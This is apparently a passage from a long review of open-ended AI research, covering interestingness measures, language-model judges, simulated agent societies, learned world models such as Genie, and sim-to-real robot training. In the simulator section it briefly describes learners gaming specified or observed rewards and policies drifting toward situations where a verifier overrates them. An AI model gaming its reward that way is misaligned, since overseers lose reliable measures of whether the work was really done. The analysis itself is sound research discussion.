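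Epiplexity separates structure from noise, but it doesn't measure whether the structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model may learn a great deal from data with high epiplexity without any of it helping on a particular task. In one experiment, they trained models on records of human chess games, with either the moves or the final position given first. Putting the final position first is harder, because the model has to infer how the game could have reached it, and the estimated epiplexity was higher for this order. After further training, the models trained this way were clearly better at judging who was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. The extra structure had a good chance of being relevant to both tasks, since both were about chess. Structure from an arbitrary automaton would be much less likely to be relevant.

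A sealed system could still use epiplexity to choose what to learn from. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) applies the measure to selecting and generating training data. This would help a generator avoid the equivalents of rules 15 and 30, but many highly structured worlds would remain, and people would care about very few of them. People had played Go for centuries before anyone wrote a program for it, so programmers already knew that people cared about it. A program that invented a billion games and ranked them by epiplexity might place one as good as Go near the top, or below millions of others that nobody would want to play.

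## Human culture as the judge of what is interesting

An open-ended system needs a way to pick out its worthwhile products, because almost everything new is worthless. For example, there are $2^{4096}$ black-and-white pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, a number with more than 1,200 digits. A program that draws them at random will practically never repeat itself, but a person watching will see only static. Choosing among new pictures is harder than making them. One proposal is to base the choice on human culture, using either living people or models trained on what people have written and drawn.

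### Why formulas make poor judges

A formula that measured how interesting something is would make human judges unnecessary, but the obvious candidates fail. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is highest for static, because most static has no description shorter than a list of its pixels. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) discuss several alternatives, including the fewest steps needed to assemble an object from basic parts. They conclude that some of these measures cannot be computed and that the others miss much of what people mean by complexity.

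Measures based on a learner's progress exclude random noise but admit many trivial tasks. A robot that has learned to put a red block on a blue one can then learn to put green on blue, and then blue on green. Each task is new and learnable, but hardly anyone would care about the series. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) call the inability to rank tasks by how interesting they are an Achilles heel of open-endedness research.

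*TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated society of language-model agents, raises a more general objection. Researchers must decide in advance what a measure will count and which differences matter, but an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty that nobody thought to measure.

### A judge made from human data

Hughes and colleagues argue that foundation models supply the missing judge. They have learned from vast amounts of human text and images, which reflect what people find interesting. They can also produce variations on an example. Changing letters in a poem at random mostly introduces misprints, whereas a language model can change the poem's mood or set it in another city. The same model can therefore perform both parts of an evolutionary search, varying candidates and selecting among them.

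Hughes and colleagues outline four overlapping ways to use this ability. A model can set goals or rewards for an agent that learns by trial and error, criticise and revise its own output, generate tasks and worlds, or drive an evolutionary search over prompts, texts and programs. Their examples include Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. A language model suggests what Voyager should attempt next and rewrites the program for that task until it works, and Voyager then stores the skill for later use. In such systems the open-ended algorithm finds new things, and the model steers it towards those that matter to people.

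The doubts about fixed datasets apply here too, because an open-ended system has to keep adapting to its own earlier products and to the observer's changing beliefs. A dataset that taught this skill would have to show how ideas develop, but people seldom record that process neatly. Libraries describe many finished inventions but contain few accounts of the half-formed ideas that led to them. A model trained on such a collection may therefore be better at recognising a good result than a promising start.

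*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, describes a system along these lines. It extends the earlier OMNI system by having language models write the training worlds as programs.

1. The system keeps an archive of tasks, including those the agent learned and those it failed to learn.
2. A language model reads a selection of these tasks and describes a new one that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
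3. A language model turns the description into code for a simulated world, with a reward and a test of success. If the code fails to run, the model tries to repair it.
4. A language model compares the new task with similar ones in the archive and rejects it if the difference is uninteresting.
5. An agent trains on the task, and the system checks whether it has succeeded.
6. The task and the result go into the archive, and the loop starts again.

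Human culture enters this loop through the pretrained models, which don't change during the run. The archive does change, so the system has a record of what it has already made, but its standard for what is interesting stays fixed. In the original OMNI experiments, choosing tasks that were both learnable and rated interesting by the model worked better than choosing at random or by learning progress alone. This is evidence that stored human judgement makes a search more efficient, though it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

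### Models that rate simulated life

Kumar and colleagues apply the idea to artificial life with a system called ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life). Their judge is CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and captions on the internet. CLIP turns any picture into a list of numbers, in such a way that pictures with similar content get similar lists. Let $v_T$ be the list for the picture a simulation shows at time $T$. ASAL looks for the simulation with the lowest value of

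$$\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{T'<T}\langle v_T,v_{T'}\rangle\Big],$$

where the angle brackets measure the similarity of two lists. Each picture counts only by its closest predecessor. If a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to one earlier picture and 0.7 to another, the formula uses 0.9. A simulation that keeps returning to old patterns therefore does badly.

The formula measures novelty and has no term for learnability, so the representation has to exclude noise. Two screens of static differ in about half their pixels, so a pixel comparison would give each new screen a high novelty score, although people would hardly notice the change.

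Kumar and colleagues tested ASAL on a family of cellular automata in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. This makes 18 cases, so there are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible sets of rules, and the researchers tested them all. Conway's Game of Life, which has fascinated people for decades, scored in the top 5 per cent, which suggests that the score partly tracks human interest. But the top 5 per cent contains about 13,000 sets of rules, so a high score is not enough to identify the few that people love.

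In a related experiment, the researchers searched for collections of simulations that differed as much as possible from one another. CLIP seemed to produce slightly more varied collections, by human standards, than DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions. Both did clearly better than comparing pixels. The judgement was qualitative, so the small difference between the two models means little. But DINOv2's good result suggests that much of the benefit comes from familiarity with what the world looks like, rather than from what people have said about it.

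A good judge also cannot make up for a simulated world that doesn't keep producing novelty. Kumar and colleagues left flocks of simulated birds and Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life, out of their search for lasting novelty because early trials suggested that novelty was hard to sustain in them.

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) describes ASAL++, a system that makes the process more like a continuing search. A person supplies an initial phrase such as "a caterpillar", and the program adjusts Lenia's settings over 2,000 search steps to make its pictures match the phrase, as scored by CLIP. A second model, Gemma-3, then generates the next target from a video of the result, and the search continues from the current settings. The researchers ran eight rounds for each of nine initial phrases. In one version,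 the program optimized only for the newest target. In the other, it optimized a single simulation to pass through the whole sequence of targets.

They scored each simulation by one minus the similarity between a picture and its closest predecessor, so higher scores mean more novelty:

| Result | Newest target only | Whole sequence of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty score | 0.052 ± 0.002 | 0.049 ± 0.002 |
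| Change from first round to last | 0.009 ± 0.004 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| Initial phrases for which the score rose | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Baid and colleagues describe the gain of 0.009 as more than two standard deviations above zero, but the nine individual results show that ±0.004 is the standard error of the average. With so few results, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.019, so chance could still explain the gain. The last round had also benefited from eight times as many search steps as the first, so even a real gain could have come from the extra search rather than from Gemma's suggestions. The score compares pictures only within one simulation, so it doesn't measure whether the eighth simulation differs from the first.

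The version that pursued only the newest target did jump between patterns that looked very different, but later patterns bore little relation to earlier ones. The version that kept the whole sequence produced more coherent histories but sometimes got stuck. In the run that started from "a flower", Gemma used the word "fragment" in each of the last four rounds. The two versions show that novelty and learnability can conflict. Eight rounds are too few to show whether a better model would avoid this problem, and Gemma-3 was small even when the researchers used it.

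### Picbreeder and the case for live judges

Before such models existed, researchers who wanted human judgement in the loop had to recruit people. The best-known case is Picbreeder, a website that Secretan, Beato and colleagues described in *Picbreeder* (2011). Visitors saw a set of pictures, each drawn by a small neural network, and chose the ones they liked. The site then bred new pictures by varying the networks behind the chosen ones. Visitors could publish their favourites, and others could breed from those. Starting from simple blobs, visitors bred recognisable butterflies, skulls and cars. The car descended from a picture of an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels, though the person who bred the face did not know it would lead to a car.

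Woolley and Stanley (2011) then had a program try to reproduce finished Picbreeder pictures by selecting whatever looked most like the target. It usually failed on the more elaborate pictures. The intermediate stages often look nothing like the finished picture, so selecting for resemblance discards them. Picbreeder's visitors had kept those stages simply because they liked them.

Picbreeder is often cited as evidence that open-ended search needs people. Kumar and colleagues accept that human intervention was essential there, but think it may have mattered because people see pictures in a particular way. If so, a model that sees pictures similarly could replace them, and ASAL tries this. Picbreeder may instead have worked because many people with different tastes used it. In that case, a single frozen model would be a poor substitute for them, though a designer could try several models or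 ask one model to judge from many points of view. To test this directly, researchers could give the same breeding program to a crowd and to a model, then have other people compare the results. The ASAL experiments did not include this comparison.

Frozen data may be enough for some parts of the judge's work but not others. The judge needs a record of what already exists. An archive inside the sandbox can cover everything the system itself has made, but not what people outside have made since the data was frozen. A judge trained only on data up to 2024 might rate a joke as fresh long after everyone had grown tired of it.

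Taste also changes. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of people's verdicts reverse each year at random. A frozen judge that agreed with people completely at the start would agree with them 95 per cent of the time after one year, 67 per cent after ten and 56 per cent after twenty, little better than chance. Replacing the judge every year with one trained on recent data would keep agreement at 95 per cent or above. This retraining requires only incoming information, so a strict sandbox could allow it. The true rate of change is unknown and surely differs between fields, with taste changing much faster in fashion than in mathematics.

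No data feed can include people's reactions to things they have never seen. If the system produces a new kind of music, recordings of older music will help a model guess whether people will like it, but only listeners can confirm the guess. Hughes and colleagues therefore see a place for people in the loop, and say the system should bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to their attention. This makes better use of people than Picbreeder did, because a model could reject the obvious rubbish and leave only a few candidates for people to judge. That would reduce the burden that Ecoffet and colleagues feared.

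### What keeps human culture going

If culture is to guide an endless search, it matters whether culture is open-ended. Hughes et al. and *TerraLingua* both treat human society as a leading example of open-endedness. The history of technology fits their definitions well. An engineer in 1900 could not have predicted the products of 2000, but studying the intervening steps makes those products easier to understand. However, this history is finite, so it cannot show that the novelty will never end.

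*TerraLingua* draws on research that attributes the growth of culture to three mechanisms. People copy one another accurately, which preserves knowledge after its inventors die but doesn't add to it. They also keep changes that turn out to be useful, and they refine or combine what they have inherited, so later inventions contain earlier ones.

Hughes and colleagues add that societies must compress what they know so that people with limited memories can still learn new discoveries. A student, for example, can learn a few laws that summarise everything written about motion, which nobody could read in full. The pattern of contact between groups may also matter. According to research that *TerraLingua* cites, groups of language models are most innovative when only some of them can communicate with one another, much as in human cultural evolution.

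This doesn't show that a culture can sustain itself without outside contact, because people constantly test their ideas against the physical world. Hughes and colleagues offer the scientific method as their model, in which people propose a hypothesis, try to refute it with evidence and record what survives. Mathematics and chess depend less on such evidence, yet they have stayed inventive for a long time. Human culture is therefore a better argument for many learners who share a memory than for any particular source of data.

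### A society inside a sandbox

A sealed system might not need human culture if it could develop its own. Its agents would judge what is interesting by choosing which ideas to copy and which to ignore. *TerraLingua* tests the first part of this idea, whether language-model agents can build a shared body of work.

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 squares whose opposite edges connect. Twenty agents start with 50 units of energy each and live for at most 100 steps. They gain energy from food and die if they run out of energy. The same language model controls every agent, but each has its own personality traits, which its offspring inherit with small random changes. An agent can move, send messages to its neighbours, give or steal energy, and reproduce. It can also write an artifact, a named piece of text that stays on the grid after its writer has died. Other agents can read it, change it, carry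 it away or destroy it. The model does not learn during a run, and the agents remember very little from step to step, so these texts are the society's main long-term memory.

The researchers ran eight versions of the world, five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. The table gives averages for six of them:

| Version | How it differed | Steps before the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
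| Basic | Scarce food, readable artifacts, little guidance about goals | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No motivation | The prompt gave only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Creative | The prompt urged agents to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Long memory | Agents saw the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, along with long memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Unreadable artifacts | Agents could write artifacts but not see or use them | 2,251 | 3.3 |

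Agents urged to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected to gather food or reproduce, and soon died out. Plentiful food did not help either, but those agents also had long memories, so it is unclear which change caused the harm. In the basic version, groups of agents wrote maps of food, plans for dividing up work and rules for sharing energy. On average, about 41 per cent of the agents in an artifact's own community read it, compared with 6 per cent of those outside.

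To measure whether artifacts built on one another, the researchers used other language models, which they call the AI Anthropologist. These models read the records after each run and traced which artifacts had influenced which. They had no effect on the society, so the agents could not learn to please them. The longest chains of influence reached an average depth of 175 in the basic version and 102 with abundant food. Chains unsurprisingly remained short where agents could not read artifacts. The depth in the basic version is more informative because it shows that agents continued to rework one another's texts over many generations.

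It is less clear whether they had much to add. Most artifacts received a novelty score of zero, and in the basic version only about 0.4 per cent scored in the medium or high range. The study reports the spread of scores over whole runs, which doesn't show whether new ideas were still appearing near the end. It also gives little evidence that the culture was useful. The societies that could not read their artifacts lasted longest, and the researchers think this was probably because the agents had less to process. This comparison is rough, with five runs of each version, but it leaves the retention of useful changes, one of the three mechanisms of human culture, without good support.

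The texts could not change the grid's physical world, so no agent could invent a plough or a granary. The researchers suggest adding artifacts that work as tools. That would give the agents a reason to prefer some ideas to others, besides how well the texts read.

### Invention or recall

It is hard to tell where the ideas in a simulated society of AI agents came from. Near the end of one run, an agent ordered all the others to report to a command hub. Others responded with manifestos for freedom and independence, and a new decree then threatened anyone who collaborated without permission. This resembles a political movement, but the model's training data already described many political movements, so the agents may have been drawing on those accounts.

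The AI Anthropologist cannot settle the matter, because it judges novelty only against earlier artifacts in the same run. It gave the highest score, 5, to a note reading "Hello, I'm alive!" because nothing like it had come before. It gave a 4 to a note about an "energy sharing hub" that agents could supposedly activate to transfer 10 units of energy. Notes in this world cannot transfer anything, and agents could already give one another energy directly. The writer seems to have imitated a familiar kind of human document without discovering anything about its own world.

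*Agentic Large Language Models* raises the same question about Project Sid, in which up to 1,000 agents lived in Minecraft. They became farmers, miners and guards, followed collective rules on taxation and spread religious ideas. Nobody scripted this behavior, but human writing contains many examples of it. A similar doubt applies to experiments in which agents developed "metanorms", or norms of punishing those who fail to punish offenders. Robert Axelrod published a well-known paper on metanorms in 1986, so a model could have learned about them from its training data.

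Experiments with arbitrary conventions provide better evidence. In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to agree on a name for something, and nobody directs the group. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that populations of language models arrive at shared names, and that a small committed minority can overturn an established one. The populations also developed strong collective preferences even when individual agents appeared unbiased. Nobody could have predicted these preferences by questioning one agent, so the interaction must have contributed something. But a preference for one arbitrary name over another is only a very small part of culture.

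The same comparison would work for richer cultures. An experimenter could ask agents that had never met another agent to write laws for a society like TerraLingua's. Whatever they wrote would count as recall, and only the society's departures from it would be evidence of invention. The experimenter could also build worlds in which familiar human customs do not work, for example because sharing energy destroys it. Agents that still developed workable customs would have had to learn from their own world.

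If a simulated culture is mostly recall, the society depends on a fixed library of existing culture, and its material is limited to what that library contains and what the agents can derive or recombine from it. If much of it is invention, the society has its own developing culture and could judge its products without us. The problem for people would then be that the agents' tastes had less and less reason to match ours as they developed. Letting agents meet people while they run, as OpenLife does, could correct this drift, but it makes the origin of any particular idea even harder to establish.

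### Taste as a ceiling

Human judgement can also hold a search back. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played winning moves that human professionals would rarely have chosen, and a filter trained on professional taste might have rejected them. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues on similar grounds that systems should learn from rewards measured in the world, because an agent that must satisfy human raters cannot discover strategies the raters don't appreciate.

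The objection is strong where human judgment replaces an available test of success, such as the rules that determine who wins a game of Go. It is weaker where taste only decides what to try first. A chemist's sense of which molecules look promising can save years of work, provided that experiments determine which ones work and that the chemist also tests some that look unpromising. However, many things people value have no test independent of human judgment, such as jokes, which fail if nobody finds them funny.

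A fixed model of human judgement also limits an open-ended system more than living people do, because people can learn. Players studied AlphaGo's strange moves and came to understand many of them, which changed their judgement of what makes a good move. A model fixed to expert opinion from 2015 would have kept rating those moves as bad. Hughes and colleagues want open-ended systems to help people learn in this way, by explaining what they produce or even by aiming to teach. They expect this to get harder as the products grow more complex, and a superhuman system's work might remain novel and learnable to the system itself long after people could no longer follow it. Requiring human judges would then limit what the system could find, but removing them would leave people unable to tell whether the findings were useful to them.

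The case for human judges therefore does not support the claim that endless novelty requires contact in principle. It supports part of the practical claim, because searching a vast space goes better with a judge that knows what people care about, but the systems that demonstrate this used stored human data. The case gives the most support to the human-relevance reading. A system with no information about human culture has nothing to guide it toward making things people want, and a fixed record of that culture becomes less reliable as tastes change and as the system's products grow less like anything in the record. Occasional updates can deal with changing tastes, but only people who see the new products can say whether they want them.

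## Physical reality as a check, and simulators learned from it

Many products of an open-ended search must both please people and work. People can say whether they want a new kind of bridge, for example, but their approval doesn't make it stable. If a system tests its designs only against its own model of the world, any mistakes in that model will carry over into the designs.

The orbit of Mercury shows how such a mistake can survive. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts with each orbit, and nineteenth-century astronomers found that it shifts about 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) more per century than Newton's laws predict. Suppose someone had built a simulator of the solar system from Newton's laws and sealed a brilliant astronomer inside. The astronomer could watch the simulated Mercury for a million years without finding a discrepancy, because the theory and the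 data would come from the same equations. The astronomer might think of Einstein's theory of gravity but would have to reject it, because it predicts an extra shift that the simulated planet doesn't make.

### Rewards from the environment

Silver and Sutton's complaint that human raters hold a system back is part of a wider case for learning from the consequences of action. *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) quotes the four changes they expect. Agents will operate in long streams of experience instead of short exchanges. They will act and observe in an environment as well as talk with people. Their rewards will come from what happens in that environment instead of from human "prejudgement", and they will plan in terms of their experience as well as in human terms.

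The change in rewards matters most here. A rater who scores a plan for cutting a building's electricity bill is guessing at the result, whereas the meter records it. If all the raters share a false belief about insulation, a system trained on their scores will learn it too, but one trained on meter readings could discover the error. According to the summary in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*, agents should use what they observe to check and update their reasoning.

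This argument is about where rewards come from, and it doesn't always require going outside the sandbox. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton say the new era began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that performed at medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned through continual interaction with a program that checks formal proofs. Its reward doesn't depend on human opinion, but the checker is software that a designer could install before sealing the sandbox.

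Outside mathematics, an environment often shows an agent what its action changed but not whether the action succeeded. *Echo* (2026) makes this point about open settings such as a digital workspace, where an agent gets no automatic signal of whether it achieved what the user wanted. *Echo* takes that signal from users' own refinements, so it still relies on human judgement, but only after people have seen the result.

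Sutton has also given a reason why contact should continue. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the "Big World Hypothesis", which Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024. It holds that the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it, so the agent perceives it as always changing and has to keep learning. The same reasoning would apply to a small neural network in a vast simulation, but whoever ran the simulation would probably have to pay for far more computing power than the agent uses.

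### Three charges against simulators

Ding and Wang argue that simulators are inadequate even in fields where they have done well. They acknowledge that training in simulation has produced robot hands that can manipulate objects, four-legged robots that cross rough ground, and sensor systems for self-driving cars, but they raise three objections to it.

One limit of a simulator is that it cannot produce an effect whose cause its designer left out. Known rules can still lead to surprises, such as AlphaZero's strategies, so it is too strong to say that a simulator is limited to its designer's categories and can produce only the states anticipated in its physics engine and object library. Real markets and machines, however, keep producing failures, combinations and opponents that nobody foresaw.

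Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* gives the example of a rocket whose sloshing fuel pushes it off course. If engineers have left sloshing out of their simulator, simulated launches will never reveal the danger. If they know enough to include it, they could probably have avoided the mistake in the real rocket. This argument is slightly too strong, because a simulator with the general equations of fluid motion would produce sloshing even if nobody had thought of it. But simulating a whole rocket in full detail is impractical, and engineers need to know how real rockets fail before they can tell which details to omit.

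Ding and Wang's second charge concerns the verifier. In a simulator, the program that decides whether a robot has grasped a cup relies on simulated friction. If the friction is wrong, the verdict is wrong too, and nobody finds out until someone runs expensive trials on a real robot. Ding and Wang put a limit on the damage. Let $V$ be the distribution of outcomes according to the verifier, $V^{*}$ the true distribution, and $C$ the largest possible size of the reward $R$. Suppose that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $V^{*}$ to $V$, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, is at most $\varepsilon$. Then

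$$\mathbb{E}_{V^{*}}[R]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{V}[R]-C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

If $C$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the true reward may be as much as 0.2 lower than the verifier's figure. More training against the same verifier doesn't reduce this possible shortfall, and halving it requires cutting $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of its value. In practice the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the limit on $\varepsilon$ has to hold for the outcomes that the trained policy produces, and training steers the policy towards situations in which the verifier overestimates the reward. A verifier that was accurate at the start of training may therefore be much less accurate by the end. Real measurements have errors too, but not the same errors as the simulator.

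The third charge is that rewards in a simulator are fragile, because a designer has to specify them and a learner may find a way to score well without doing what the designer meant. In a market, the reward can be an observed fact, such as a payment that has cleared. But someone still has to choose cleared payments as the reward, and a seller can earn them with worthless vitamin pills. Observing a reward avoids mistakes in simulating it, but the designer can still choose the wrong one. Ding and Wang accept that learners can game observed rewards as well.

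They also want contact with reality to come from environments that pay for themselves, allow independent verification, combine a digital loop with a physical one, are large and varied, and respond to agents in a stable way. Stability matters because errors multiply. If each step of a six-step purchase works 90 per cent of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53 per cent of the time. Scientific instruments rarely qualify, because they seldom pay for themselves. This is an odd result for a theory about checking ideas against reality, since scientists do that mainly with instruments. The criteria fit online commerce best. Both authors work for Alibaba, a commerce company, and they admit that platforms for finding suppliers are their only well-developed example.

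Ding and Wang predict that commercial environments that meet their criteria will beat both pure simulation and self-generated data in three ways. Learners should need fewer examples, loops that train on their own outputs should take longer to degenerate, and systems should more often discover concepts that people did not already have. Ding and Wang propose to compare all three sources of training data, and they say they will retract their position if specified null results appear. Because this comparison is part of a research agenda, measurements have to come from other work, mainly in robotics.

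### How a learned world model produces the next frame

A designer can avoid some of these objections by training a simulator on recordings of the world. Learned world models such as Google DeepMind's Genie series work this way, and an agent can then train in them without further input from the outside world.

As Google's *Project Genie* explains, Genie 3 generates the path ahead while the user moves through the world. In outline, such a model works like this:

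1. A text description or a picture determines the opening frame.
2. A user or an agent acts, for example by pressing the key to move forward.
3. The network takes in the action, the recent frames and the description, and generates a frame that is likely to come next.
4. The new frame joins the history, and the process repeats.

If $x_t$ is the frame at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $c$ the description, the network draws the next frame from a probability distribution:

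$$x_{t+1}\sim p_{\phi}\big(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-k},\dots,x_t,\ a_t,\ c\big).$$

Here $k$ determines how far back the model's input goes, and $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. Developers train the model by adjusting $\phi$ to make the frames that came next in the recordings more probable. Video alone doesn't include which key somebody pressed, so the developers must record the actions or use another model to infer them.

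A conventional game engine keeps a list of objects and their positions, so a teapot behind the player will still be there when the player turns round. In the scheme above, the teapot persists only if the model's record of recent frames still contains it. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that Genie 3, released in August 2025, keeps up to a minute of its output in memory, which lets visitors return to places they have left.

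A model trained on recordings can also get cause and effect wrong. Suppose the people in the recordings only push doors they know are unlocked. The model will learn that doors open when pushed, and an agent that trains inside it will never meet a locked one. The agent would discover the error the first time it pushed a real locked door. More footage of the same kind would not help, because it would not show the results of actions that people in the recordings don't take. The limits on closed loops also apply here, since an agent inside the model can learn no more about the outside world than the recordings and the designers put there.

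### Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that users can change the weather, move the camera or add characters by typing instructions while the simulation runs, and that the model generates sound along with the pictures. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, Gemini Omni, another of the company's models, helps base the worlds on how real things look and behave, and other Gemini models help keep them coherent.

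Sources disagree about how long a world lasts, but none gives more than a few minutes. The Indian Express says a world stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice the limit for Genie 3. Google DeepMind's page mentions a few minutes of continuous interaction. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), which covers the release to subscribers on 18 November, reports about one minute of continuous use and says Google has extended Genie 3 sessions from 60 seconds to as long as three minutes. Yet Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, had already claimed consistency for a few minutes. The figures probably measure different things, since a service may end a session before the picture starts to drift.

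Longer simulated worlds are hard to achieve because errors accumulate. Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second, or 1,440 a minute. If one frame in 1,000 introduced an error that later frames inherited, the chance of getting through a minute without an error would be about 24 per cent, and through two minutes about 6 per cent. For an even chance of an hour without one, the rate would have to fall to about one frame in 125,000. The real error rate is unknown, but Google DeepMind lists drifting details and objects that fail to persist among Genie 4's limitations, and the problem gets worse in longer simulations.

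The company calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, and says its robotics experiment opens up an infinite playground for robot simulations. Genie 3's developers also promised an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated worlds in NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. In the robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the simulation renders. Mynavi News reports that one demonstration showed the humanoid robot Apollo playing checkers.

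The captions make it hard to treat such a simulation as a test of the plan. If a caption describes a robot picking up a piece, Genie 4 is being prompted to show that, whether or not the robot's fingers could hold the piece. Another of Google DeepMind's examples describes a robot arm that pipettes liquid into a laboratory plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks", and the sparks appear because they are in the prompt. This is ideal for making films, but finding out what the liquid would really do requires a simulator that can produce a different outcome from the one in the prompt.

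The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* adds that two minutes is short for a long training run. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, accept that world models can help with training and planning, but point out that a generated landscape may look boundless while running in a simulator that anyone can reset. They also class Genie 3 as a company preview, meaning there is good evidence that the system exists but no independent replication.

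### What SIMA 2 learned in generated worlds

SIMA 2, the agent that practised inside Genie 3, is a Gemini model that sees the screen and controls a game with keyboard and mouse. It learned to do this mostly from recordings of people playing games. The recordings were essential, because ordinary Gemini models, which had learned from a very large library of text and video but lacked this training, succeeded at only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of the tasks in *SIMA 2*.

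SIMA 2 can then improve without further demonstrations. One Gemini model sets a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The developers had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of examples. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The developers first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. At the start, the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it reached the success threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. In a second trial, in which Gemini also chose the practice tasks, the agent learned to use the game's unfamiliar crafting menu. When people then told it what to do, it built a shelter within an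 hour, which the original agent could not do. The shelter is better evidence than the scores, because whether an agent has built one depends on the game's own rules.

Genie 3 provides no such independent check. SIMA 2 practised in generated cities, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. It improved on these training tasks and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom. This is encouraging, because the two kinds of scene look very different. But one learned model generated the mushroom and another scored whether the agent had reached it, so neither could expose an error that both shared. People could check the scores by rescoring the videos, but to check the generated worlds they would have to give the agent comparable tasks in a real street or wood.

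The generator and the judge increasingly overlap. Mynavi News reports that in Genie 4, Gemini models help keep the world coherent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash can guide an agent, inspect the generated video and decide whether each step succeeded. This makes the system easier to use, but the judge becomes less independent of the world it is judging.

### How much real data a robot needs

Robots provide a direct test of whether simulated experience is useful in the real world. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a simulator and reality, which causes policies to perform worse when they move from simulation to the real system. Researchers can reduce the gap by measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match, and they can also train on simulated and real data together.

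Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Out and Getting Back*, tested how much such adjustments help. A robot arm with a dexterous hand had to pick objects off a moving conveyor belt and sort them by colour. The team collected 100 demonstrations of a person controlling the robot remotely and generated about 1,500 simulated demonstrations. They varied the simulation in two ways. "World grounding" meant matching its cameras, objects and robot controls to the real equipment. "Behaviour grounding" meant deriving the simulated movements from human demonstrations rather than a planning program.

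They then tested each policy in 50 trials on the real robot. A policy trained only on the 100 real demonstrations succeeded 52 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval about 38 to 65). Adding fully grounded simulation raised this to 86 per cent (about 74 to 93). These intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. On average, world grounding added 18 percentage points and behaviour grounding 10, but many of the finer comparisons have overlapping intervals, and Liu and colleagues treat them as trends.

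The most striking result came from the company's own foundation model, which had already learned from other data. Trained on 100 real demonstrations and 1,500 grounded simulated ones, it succeeded in 90 per cent of trials, at least matching the same model trained on 1,000 real demonstrations. In a later test with more realistic images, 25 real and 75 simulated demonstrations led to 17 successes in 24 trials, compared with 16 in 24 for 100 real ones. Both comparisons suggest that good simulation can replace most of the real demonstrations for this task. However, they cover no other tasks and include few trials. With 50 trials, a measured success rate of 90 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 79 and 96 per cent.

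The number of demonstrations also understates the amount of contact with reality. To build the grounded world, the team calibrated cameras, weighed objects and recorded how the robot arm responded to commands. The simulator could then reuse this information about the real system in every simulated attempt. Such measurements are necessary, but they take relatively little work because they are made only once.

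The robot probably also learned in simulation how to recover from mistakes. In one trial, it missed an object and then moved quickly along the belt to catch it. The human demonstrations contained few such recoveries because the team had discarded failed attempts. Liu and colleagues think their policies imitate people in familiar situations and rely on simulated experience in unfamiliar ones. That reliance can cause failures. One policy, trained on only 10 real demonstrations and a poorly matched simulation, picked up an object with a two-finger pinch typical of the simulated data and then never let go. Liu and colleagues present these selected examples as illustrations, not proof.

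It's hard to know in advance which features of reality a simulator must get right. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which errors in the physics did more harm than errors in the images, and another in which image quality mattered more than the details of contact between objects. Which errors matter seems to depend on the task and the policy, so a team needs at least some real trials to find out.

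### How well simulated scores predict real ones

A simulator can also be used to test policies, which requires only that they do well or badly there for the same reasons as in reality. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, describes a benchmark of 44 simulated tasks. The developers tuned the simulated robot arms until their movements matched those of the real ones to within millimetres. They report a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

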